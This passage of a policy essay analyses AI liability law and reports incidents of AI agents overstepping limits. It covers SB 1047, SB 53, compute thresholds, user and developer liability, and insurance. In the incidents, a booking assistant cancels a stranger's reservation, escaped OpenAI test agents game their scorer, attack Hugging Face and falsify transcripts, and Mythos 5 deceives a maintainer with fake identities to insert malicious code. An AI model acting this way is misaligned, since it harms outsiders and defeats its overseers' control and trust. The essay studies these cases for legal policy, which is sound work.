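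But the duty was to take reasonable care, and a court could hardly call it unreasonable not to do the impossible. For an open-weight developer, the important question would have been whether releasing the model was reasonable given what the company knew, or should have known, at the time. The liability would therefore have been less frightening than "indefinite" suggests, but still not small, because a company's lawyers could not have predicted how a jury would judge a release five years later, after somebody had used the model in an attack.

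Supporters answered the objection that the bill threatened open source by pointing to its thresholds. *d/acc* makes the same argument, and Buterin thought that even Llama 3 was probably below the compute limit. Meta's figures support him. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model Meta had released by the summer of 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a little over a third of the limit. No student or start-up would reach the other threshold, $100 million in training costs, by accident.

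The thresholds were less reassuring about the next generation of models. Meta would have crossed them if its next model had used about three times as much training compute at similar prices. People who build on open models depend heavily on a few companies willing to publish expensive ones, so if Meta had stopped publishing, a start-up with no duties under SB 1047 would still have lost its best free model. Buterin's answer addresses who had to comply, but the more serious version of the objection concerns everyone who builds on those companies' models.

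Supporters also argued, correctly, that reasonable care was a familiar legal standard. It is easier to defend than a new licensing system. However, courts work out what reasonable care requires by deciding many similar cases, and nobody had litigated a mass-casualty attack carried out with a language model. The bill's safety protocols and industry comparisons were partly a substitute for such cases.

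The bill had wide political support at first. The Senate passed it 32 to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The document opens by quoting current and former employees of frontier AI companies on the danger that people could lose control of autonomous systems.

### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), the governor accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that it might need to act without Congress. He objected to the bill's use of cost and size to decide which models to regulate. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict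 standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

These complaints call for quite different bills, and Newsom did not choose between them. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a bill should cover more developers, which would have alarmed the defenders of open source far more than SB 1047 did. Deployers and users should bear more of the duties if what matters most is how a model is used.

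Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, attacked the second approach in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* (2024). If a dangerous system already exists, he argued, the state can tell people not to use it in certain ways but cannot make them, or the system itself, obey. This seems right for catastrophic misuse of a published model, since the attacker is already breaking a much more serious law. The argument is weaker for hospitals, banks and other deployers that could lose their licences. Newsom's examples of critical decisions and sensitive data mostly involve such deployers, and SB 1047 was never meant to address those uses.

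### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report shaped Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting frontier companies to design their own safety practices while giving the state ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

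SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, published safety plans, serious incident reporting and whistleblower protections. It dropped the general duty of reasonable care and the shutdown requirement. Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that liability provisions were also removed after industry lobbying.

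Amendments to SB 53, a later bill, cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They also excused false statements that a company had made reasonably and in good faith, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm. Anthropic supported the bill. SB 53 gave victims of AI accidents almost nothing, because it requires companies to publish safety plans but does not make them compensate victims when those plans fail.

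The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 tested the compromise. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the incident met SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now wants SB 53 strengthened.

Wiener's claim is plausible but depends on facts about the model. SB 1047 required a report when a covered model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Agents that break out of a test and attack another company nearly fit that description. Unlike much product liability law, the duty also applied to models still in testing. But to be covered, the model would have had to exceed both thresholds, and the break-in itself caused far less than $500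 million in damage. The bill might have led to a report, and perhaps a penalty if OpenAI had been careless, while the law that Newsom signed led to neither.

Newsom has since returned to some of the ideas he vetoed. His executive order of September 18, 2026 asked for recommendations on kill switches, mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On November 18 his office released next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). California has also created a system of voluntary audits. Passing one will be relevant to a developer's liability but not conclusive, which is almost exactly the status SB 1047 gave to a good safety protocol.

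### How the thresholds aged

Buterin's main evidence that the bill was overfitted to the technology of 2024 was DeepSeek's $6 million model. The technical report for that model, DeepSeek-V3, gives a cost of $5.58 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This covers the training of the final model, including the later stages that turn it into an assistant. It excludes earlier research and experiments, staff pay and the purchase price of the chips, so building a company able to train DeepSeek-V3 cost far more than $6 million.

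That correction does not help defend SB 1047, however, because the bill measured cost in much the same way. It counted the market price of the computing power used to train the model and ignored salaries and research. The $6 million figure is therefore about right for judging whether the bill would have applied, even though it is misleading about what DeepSeek spent.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion parameters active at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The table compares this with Llama and with the bill's limits.

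| | Training operations | Computing cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's thresholds | More than 10²⁶ | More than $100 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About $62 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About $5.6 million |

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about one-thirtieth of the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and cost about one-eighteenth of its $100 million threshold. The bill would have let regulators change the operations threshold from 2027, but it fixed the cost threshold except for inflation, so regulators could not have covered cheaper models, however dangerous they became. Falling prices would also have exempted some large models. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, but only $97 million at $1.40.

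The early drafts had guarded against this by also covering models that could be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, whatever their cost. The June amendments removed that clause and added the $100 million floor, which reassured small developers. Buterin's two judgments about the bill both concern this floor. It was his reason for thinking that open source was safe, and it was also the part of the bill that went out of date fastest. The deleted clause would have lasted longer, but as methods improved it would have covered cheaper and cheaper models, including open ones.

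Evidence from Anthropic has made the problem look worse. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. The count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Those models would have been outside SB 1047 even though one of the world's richest AI companies made them.

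This goes further than the DeepSeek example. In 2025 one could still see DeepSeek as an unusually thrifty follower while the leaders kept spending more. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected most major laboratories to cross the 10²⁶ threshold soon. Some presumably have, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may be above it. Kaplan's disclosure doesn't rule that out. But a threshold that covers only a company's best model misses much of what its customers use every day.

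Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Many of them will be unremarkable by then.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the method for a more modest purpose, as a first filter for choosing which models deserve tests and risk assessments. It argues that regulators should update the filter and combine it with other measures, and that they can apply it before there is a model to test. SB 1047 did use its thresholds to decide who had to run tests. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, it doesn't trigger the test that would have revealed the danger.

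Kaplan proposes instead looking at what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors, with independent evaluators checking the results. This accounts better for improvements made after initial training. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after that first stage, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. But a cost threshold is simpler for a small developer, which can read its cloud bill and know that the law does not apply. Under a capability test, it might have to pay for an evaluation to find out.

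The newer liability proposals have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill applies the threshold to individual models, so it would not cover most of the 2026 Claude models. The ARCH Act's company-wide test could cover them, but only if Anthropic has done at least one larger training run. Ordinary negligence law has no such gap, but it also doesn't exempt a hobbyist who publishes a model for free.

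## Does the user still decide what an AI agent does?

Buterin's case for user liability rests on the claim that the user decides how to use the AI. This is true of someone who asks a chatbot a question, because nothing happens until they act on the answer. But once a user gives an agent a goal, some tools and perhaps some limits, it acts by itself and may take hundreds of steps that nobody reads.

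A user who orders an agent to break into a competitor's network has chosen the harm. An agent might also pick a harmful method for an innocent task, such as threatening a debtor's family to collect a debt, in which case the user has chosen only the goal. Or it could do something unrelated to its task, such as sending money to strangers when it should be sorting photographs, and then the user has chosen only to run the agent.

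When deciding liability, it makes more sense to ask whether the user approved an agent's method, or should have expected it, than whether the instructions spelled it out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told PBS that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions their instructions did not explicitly outline. That is too broad a test for liability, because an agent that did only what its instructions spelled out would be of little use. Three incidents from the summer of 2026 show how hard it can be to tell what a user approved or should have expected.

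### The gym waitlist

An Australian man asked his AI assistant to book him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months further ahead than the system normally allowed. He then asked it to move him up a waitlist. The assistant found that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

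Andrew was the user. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* identifies the assistant as OpenClaw, an open-source program built on Anthropic's model Claude. If Andrew ran OpenClaw himself, he was also the deployer. Anthropic was the model's developer. The programmers behind OpenClaw don't fit any of these roles well, because they wrote the software that turns a model into an agent but didn't train the model and probably didn't know Andrew existed.

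The agent used a harmful method, removing the stranger from the waitlist, to carry out an innocent task. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD 2026), which advises the public on computer security, notes that Andrew did not explicitly approve the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. Still, he had asked for something that would put him ahead of other people. If he knew how the agent had got him the earlier bookings, he also had fair warning of how it might handle the next request. A court would probably blame him more readily for the removal than for those first bookings.

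The least-cost avoider may have been the gym or whoever supplied its booking system, rather than any of these parties. Either could have used a basic permission check to stop customers from cancelling each other's reservations.

Nobody is likely to sue over a fitness class, but the same behaviour on a hospital's waiting list could harm somebody's health. A business in Andrew's position would also face greater legal risk. The Australian law firm Mallesons thinks organisations will often be liable under consumer, contract, privacy and negligence law for what their agents do.

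### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a target program and retrieve a hidden code. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened.

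*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. Many had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had set by mistake, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of the test.

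The attack began as a harmful way to get a passing score, but some agents drifted away from the task completely. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercise, because the results might help other agents. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had taken on work that originated with a single coordinating agent. OpenAI had set these agents' goals, but by then the agents were partly following instructions from other software.

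KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, points out that OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to break into another company's servers. That distinction would matter a lot if a customer had launched the agents and wanted to blame the developer. But OpenAI was the user, deployer and developer, so Buterin and Weil could agree on whom to sue, although Weil would make OpenAI pay even if it had been careful.

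There is a good case that OpenAI was not monitoring its test. According to KQED, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help, and OpenAI realised only days later that its own test was the source. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this year's incidents had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them.

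California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A coalition of state attorneys general had already complained in August. One of them, Brenna Bird of Iowa, said that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company.

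These accusations concern OpenAI's own conduct, so a court can judge them without deciding whether an AI agent can do wrong. If AB 316 applies to the state's claims, OpenAI cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defense, but it can still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. Wijk and colleagues mention earlier incidents during training, which fell outside their investigation. If those incidents resembled the July attack, they would help California's case considerably. Even a clear win for the state would not settle how a court should treat a customer who rents a model from OpenAI and gives it a task, because no such customer was involved.

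### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent went outside the simulation and tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

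AISI was both user and deployer, since it set the task and supplied the tools, and Anthropic was the developer. Much of the evidence points towards the user. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks. It had no system designed to monitor the runs live, and it had not told the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a badly configured prompt also gave the agent the impression that it could not solve the task within the rules.

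But the agent broke the rules in other runs where it had everything it needed. AISI adds that it was previously unclear whether a model trained to behave as people intend would need specific instructions not to deceive strangers. A user could reasonably expect that it wouldn't.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the code, inserted up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

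After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it gave that answer even more often, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A clear prohibition therefore made a large difference, and might have made a larger one in the user's own instructions, where people normally put such limits. Asking the model beforehand whether it would be wrong to attack a bystander would have helped the user far less. The models would have said that it was wrong, but six of the seven in this experiment frequently attacked after giving such an answer. The exception was the newer Claude Opus 5.5, though the researchers suspect that it behaved better partly because it more often recognised that it might be being tested.

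The maintainer probably has no negligence claim against anyone, because the attack failed and did no damage. Neither user nor developer liability does much about a near miss, even an alarming one.

| Incident | What the user asked for | User | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym waitlist | A class, then a better place on a waitlist | Andrew | Probably Andrew | Anthropic |
| Hugging Face | Solutions to hacking exercises | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
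| Software project | Data from a simulated network | UK AISI | UK AISI | Anthropic |

None of the incidents involved a business that offered a finished agent to a separate customer. They are therefore test cases for whether to blame users or developers, but provide little evidence about an intermediary such as the company behind the crop-planning application.

### Why an agent is not like an employee

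Vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers liable for what their employees do, would make Andrew liable for the waitlist even if no one proved he was careless. Schneier's comparison of agents to staff makes this seem natural.

The legal difficulty is that an employer is liable for a wrong the employee has committed, and under current law an AI agent can't commit one. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the law imposes duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a legal person, so it has no duty to break. Claude therefore committed no legal wrong against the stranger on the waitlist that Andrew could be liable for as an employer would be.

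Courts could avoid this problem by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. This test works well enough in the gym case, where a human assistant who secretly cancelled a stranger's reservation would at least have a case to answer. It works badly for Mythos 5 because fraud generally requires knowingly deceiving someone, and the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was a simulated character. When asked directly, it could also say that he was real, so a judge would have to choose which to treat as its state of mind. LawAI expects the comparison to get harder as agents copy themselves, erase their own memories or deal with hundreds of people at once.

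The essay argues instead for imposing legal duties on AI agents themselves, without giving them rights. An agent could then commit a wrong, and the person it worked for could be liable for it, as an employer would be. This is a big change if the only aim is to make users pay, which a legislature could do more simply by treating an agent's acts as the user's own.

Employer-style liability would also leave gaps. Employers are usually liable only for wrongs connected with the job, so the owner of the photographs might owe nothing if the agent sends money to strangers. That seems fair to a user who had no influence over what happened, but the victim would then have to seek compensation from the developer. It isn't even obvious who the employer is, since Andrew gave Claude its instructions, while Anthropic trained it and could withdraw it from service.

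A user can still be liable for their own negligence, such as choosing an agent carelessly, giving it more access than the task requires or ignoring signs of trouble. A court can judge this conduct without treating the agent as a person.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who co-sponsored the AI LEAD Act, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a bill that would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, October 1, 2026). Hawley had already sent OpenAI 16 questions about Hugging Face and called its conduct "reckless" (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

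If both parties were liable, a victim would not have to work out whether the user or the model was responsible for a particular step, though the two defendants would still have to divide the loss. If "operator" includes individuals, the bill could apply to Andrew as well as Anthropic. In the Hugging Face case, it would apply to OpenAI in both capacities.

Criminal liability is a harder problem. American law on hacking generally punishes people who intentionally enter a computer system without permission. If prosecutors must prove that kind of intent, the bill probably wouldn't cover any of the three incidents, because nobody seems to have meant for an agent to attack an outsider. If they don't have to prove it, someone could be prosecuted for asking an agent to get them a place in a fitness class. Requiring recklessness would be a sensible middle course, because it would cover an operator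 who knew that an agent tended to break into systems and ran it anyway.

### Deciding what to delegate

A decentralist can accept that users don't choose every step an agent takes and still want them to be liable. The user decides whether to delegate the task, how much access to grant, and which actions need approval. Having to pay for whatever the agent does gives users a reason to avoid agents they cannot supervise, or to buy one that asks before it does something irreversible, which is the effect Buterin wants.

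AISI's response to its own incident supports him. AISI is tightening control of internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that each task has a legitimate solution. A user can do all of this without changing the model. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. But AISI has a security team. Andrew could have limited his assistant's permissions, but he would first have had to know that it might attack a booking system.

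Liability can guide users' decisions about whether to let an agent work unsupervised only if they know roughly how often it uses methods they would reject. Suppose a shop saves $5 of staff time per task by leaving its agent unsupervised, but each time the agent uses a harmful method, it costs an outsider $10,000, which the shop must pay. Leaving the agent unsupervised is worthwhile only if this happens less than once in 2,000 tasks. To be 95% confident of that, the shop would need about 6,000 tasks without an incident. At ten tasks a day this takes 600 days, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

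Published test results help users only if the test conditions resemble their own. In AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. A buyer might sensibly prefer the second model for security work, but the tests involved difficult hacking tasks with the filters off, so they are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave when booking a gym class. Users would need rates for ordinary tasks and for tasks that turn out to be impossible, since AISI thinks impossible tasks make agents more likely to break the rules.

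They would also need to know whether an agent obeys prohibitions, which of its actions are irreversible, and whether its records are reliable. Reading the records is not always enough. In Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments, models considered real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined.

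Liable users would have good reason to demand this information, and developers of reliable agents would have good reason to publish it. But users cannot verify a developer's figures on their own. User liability for agents would therefore work much better alongside independent testing, or a rule making developers pay when they conceal what they know. Without either, users would have to guess which agents are reliable, and the fear of being sued would deter them from using reliable agents about as much as dangerous ones.

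## Users who cannot pay

Liability makes users careful only if they have something to lose. A user is judgment-proof if they have too little money to pay what a court awards or if nobody can find them. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) treats these as separate problems. Attackers in hiding call for different remedies from people who are easy to sue but have little money.

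### How wealth affects care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how a lack of money changes behaviour. Suppose someone with wealth *W* might cause a loss *L*, and can reduce the probability *p(x)* of causing it by taking care that costs *x*. Society does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. But a court cannot collect more than the person owns. Under strict liability, someone who cares only about their own average costs will therefore minimise

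$$x + p(x)\min(W, L).$$

People whose wealth is smaller than the loss they might cause ignore part of that loss. Liability gives someone with $30,000 no more reason to avoid a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one. Such people take too little care and take up dangerous activities too readily. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

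Consider again the $50,000 safeguard that cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. For a user with $200,000, it only reduces expected liability from $200 to $20. Nobody spends $50,000 to save $180, so the user skips it. Under strict liability, the safeguard is worth buying only if

$$W > \frac{50{,}000}{0.001 - 0.0001} \approx 55.6 \text{ million dollars}.$$

Very few individuals or small businesses have that much. The user with $200,000 also has too little reason to leave the system off. They will run it for any benefit above $200, even though it exposes other people to $1 million of expected harm.

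The threshold does not depend on the size of the harm. Once a harm exceeds everything a user owns, they lose the same amount whether it is $1 billion or $100 billion. The threshold depends on the price of the precaution and how much it reduces the risk, so the problem is worst for expensive precautions against rare disasters. It is much smaller for ordinary accidents. If a $500 wind sensor cuts the chance of killing a neighbour's orchard from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500, it is worth buying for any farm with more than about $28,000 to lose.

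Negligence does slightly better than strict liability because a careful user owes nothing under negligence, so the safeguard removes all of the user's expected liability instead of nine-tenths of it.

| User's wealth | Liability avoided under strict liability | Liability avoided under negligence | Buys the $50,000 safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $180 | $200 | Under neither rule |
| $5 million | $4,500 | $5,000 | Under neither rule |
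| $52 million | $46,800 | $52,000 | Only under negligence |
| $1 billion | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | Under both rules |

Shavell proves more generally that people with very little are careless under both rules, but that negligence gets people to take full care at a lower level of wealth. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds the opposite when care costs money instead of effort. A court can't take money already spent on a safeguard, so care is a little cheaper for someone who could still lose everything. In this example the discount is only about $5, because the accident happens once in 10,000 times with the safeguard, so negligence still has the lower threshold. Neither rule helps with the user who has $200,000.

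Deployers can be judgment-proof too. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem in AI legal services, where the provider is often a young company with limited funds. Many customers turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer, and they would need a lawyer to sue the provider.

### The average customer

Buterin replies in *d/acc* that the average customer is worth suing, so developers would still want to build products that protect customers from liability. Poorer users would presumably get safer models because richer users had insisted on them.

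Whether this works depends less on customers' average wealth than on whether the developer can sell safety separately. Suppose a developer has 100 customers, and each customer's use carries the risk in the example. One customer is a company worth $10 billion, and the other 99 are individuals with $200,000 each. Their average wealth is about $100 million, well above the threshold, but the 99 individuals are far below it.

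If the developer can build the safeguard into the model for $50,000, for example by training it not to attack strangers, the company will pay for it because it saves $900,000 in expected liability. Everyone then gets the safer model, and Buterin is right. But if the safeguard is a monitoring service, such as staff who check an agent's work, and it costs $50,000 per account, the company will buy it and the individuals won't. Without it, their accounts leave $89 million of expected harm that the service would have prevented.

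Solvent customers must also bring in enough revenue to influence the developer. A bank may want an agent that asks before every irreversible step, while hobbyists may switch to a rival that doesn't. A developer that makes most of its money from hobbyists will probably build what they prefer. Customers have even less influence over free software, because the programmers who give it away have no sales to lose. Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that OpenClaw, the program that booked Andrew's gym classes, had more than 260,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by March 2026. Stars are more like bookmarks than a count of users, but they suggest a large following among people who run agents on their own machines. Those people may still pay for the model behind the agent.

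Customers also need to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, which few can do alone. An insurer might do it for them. According to Fortune (2025), the start-up AIUC planned to offer a safety standard for agents, independent audits in which testers try to make the agents fail, and insurance priced by how safe the agents are. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it is probably a better judge than most customers, though it too has little accident history to go on.

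Buterin's argument works best if customers can use contracts to pass the risk back to the developer. Existing contracts give some idea of whether they can.

### What AI companies promise their customers

The best evidence for Buterin's mechanism comes from copyright. In September 2023, Microsoft acknowledged that some customers worried about infringement claims over the output of its Copilot assistants (Microsoft, 2023). It promised to take responsibility for the legal risk, on the condition that customers use the product's built-in safeguards, such as content filters (Virtualization Review, 2023). Customers' fear of liability thus led a large supplier to take on their risk, and the supplier used its promise to make them more careful.

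However, Microsoft limited the promise to paid commercial services and excluded free, consumer and custom-built products, so it mainly protected the customers most likely to be solvent.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, promise to cover business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer ignored safety features, altered the output or combined it with another company's product. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also cover business customers against intellectual property claims. Neither company's standard terms promise to cover a customer whose AI agent injures a stranger or deletes a supplier's records.

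In its contract, OpenAI makes users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, reasoning that users decide how much access and authority to give them. Buterin reasons the same way, but OpenAI wrote the contract and benefits from it.

The contracts also cap what a customer can recover. Anthropic limits each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses, such as lost profits. A May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, since replaced, had the same limit, with exceptions for gross negligence and willful misconduct. For consumers, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the limit at 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater.

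A cap limits how much a customer can recover after paying an injured stranger, though it does not bind the stranger. If a business spends $1,000 a month on a model and has to pay $2 million because of a flaw in the model, it could recover at most $12,000 under a cap of this kind.

Some indemnities protect the developer instead of the customer. Under the 2025 agreement, customers had to cover OpenAI for other people's claims related to the applications they built, and the cap did not apply. If the crop-planning application had used OpenAI's model on those terms, the owner of the dead orchard could have sued OpenAI, and OpenAI could have tried to recover the money from the software company. Anthropic asks customers to cover claims related to the data they supply or to use that breaks its rules, which is easier to defend because customers largely control both.

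Such terms are common. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, reports that 88% of AI vendors in a contract database cap their liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors generally. Only 33% of the AI vendors cover third-party intellectual property claims, and only 17% promise that their product will work as documented, compared with 42% of software vendors. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently made users responsible for the results, however much of the work an agent had done on its own. Pandit (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, found that the terms of six generative AI services, free and paid, made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, while giving them little information about how the model worked.

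All this counts against Buterin's reply but does not refute it. A large bank can probably negotiate better terms than the standard ones. It is still unclear when users are liable for their agents, so customers have had less reason to demand protection than they would under a clear rule of user liability. Buterin predicts that products will become safer, and developers can make them safer without promising to pay for accidents.

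Still, a promise to pay is the most useful assurance for a customer who cannot test a model, and a developer confident that its model is safe should expect the promise to cost little. Three years after Microsoft's copyright promise, the standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic include no similar promise for agents. Copyright may be a special case, because the developer alone chose the training data, whereas the damage an agent does also depends on how the customer uses it.

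### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

The law could require users to carry liability insurance, as it does with drivers. Few judgment-proof users would buy it voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium covers money they could never have been made to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a mandate avoids this problem because people pay for the expected harm in advance, through their premiums. It cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies with too few assets behave as the theory predicts, and evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

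The effect of insurance depends heavily on whether the insurer can check for the safeguard. For full cover against the $1 billion harm, an insurer that only broke even would charge $1 million without the safeguard and $100,000 with it. The user with $200,000 could afford the lower premium and the safeguard, which together cost $150,000. But if the insurer cannot check whether the safeguard is there, it has to charge $1 million, which this user cannot afford. A richer user could pay that premium but would have no reason to buy the safeguard. Shavell proves that compulsory full insurance leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe the care taken, and to no care if they cannot.

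Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that the best requirement may be for less than full cover, because some people cannot afford the full premium even though their activity is worth more than the harm it risks. In this example, $60 million of cover is enough to give the user a reason to adopt the safeguard, which would cost $50,000 and save $54,000 by cutting the premium from $60,000 to $6,000. The user's total cost would be $56,000, instead of $150,000 with full cover. Victims would bear any loss above the cover, and some people would run the system even though it did more expected harm than good. A requirement of $1 million would have almost no effect on care here, since the safeguard would reduce the premium by only $900.

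Insurers might also refuse to sell the cover. The Star's *Who covers AI business blunders?* (2026) reports that some standard policies now exclude all AI-related mishaps, and that a property company that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee had to buy a special policy. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that insurers more widely are moving towards either covering AI explicitly or excluding it. If the law requires insurance that nobody sells, small users cannot legally use the system. Large companies often still can, because most of the statutes Shavell examined let people use their own assets to make up for missing cover.

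Enforcing compulsory insurance would be a further burden. The police can check a driver's insurance by looking up a number plate, but the state would need some way of watching private computers to find out who is running an uninsured model at home.

A minimum-assets rule bars people who have too little to lose, so nobody has to inspect anyone's precautions. Shavell finds that it can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe care, because insurance then makes people less careful. When they can observe it, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best asset requirement.

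A minimum asset requirement excludes people for being poor, even if they would be careful and could pay for the harm they cause on average. In his 1986 article, Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but has expected losses of only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who could easily pay the $100,000. In the AI example, the requirement would have to be about $55.6 million to ensure that every user had a reason to buy the safeguard under strict liability. That would exclude nearly all the people whose access Buterin wants to protect.

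### Shell companies

A company can choose how much of its wealth to put at risk, but Buterin's argument about the average customer treats the customer's wealth as fixed. Suppose a company worth $1 billion moves its AI agent into a subsidiary that owns $200,000. Shareholders, including parent companies, normally do not have to pay a company's debts, so the parent can expect to lose at most what it put into the subsidiary. Under strict liability, the parent's expected costs fall from $150,000 with the safeguard to $200 without it. A solvent user gains more from such an arrangement as user liability becomes stricter.

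*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face attack, proposed making whoever deploys a model liable for its actions, even criminally. One commenter replied that any individual who wanted to run an AI should then form a company just for that purpose. Another expected businesses to set up shell companies to absorb the liability for dangerous models. These are only predictions, but forming a company is cheap and the potential saving is large.

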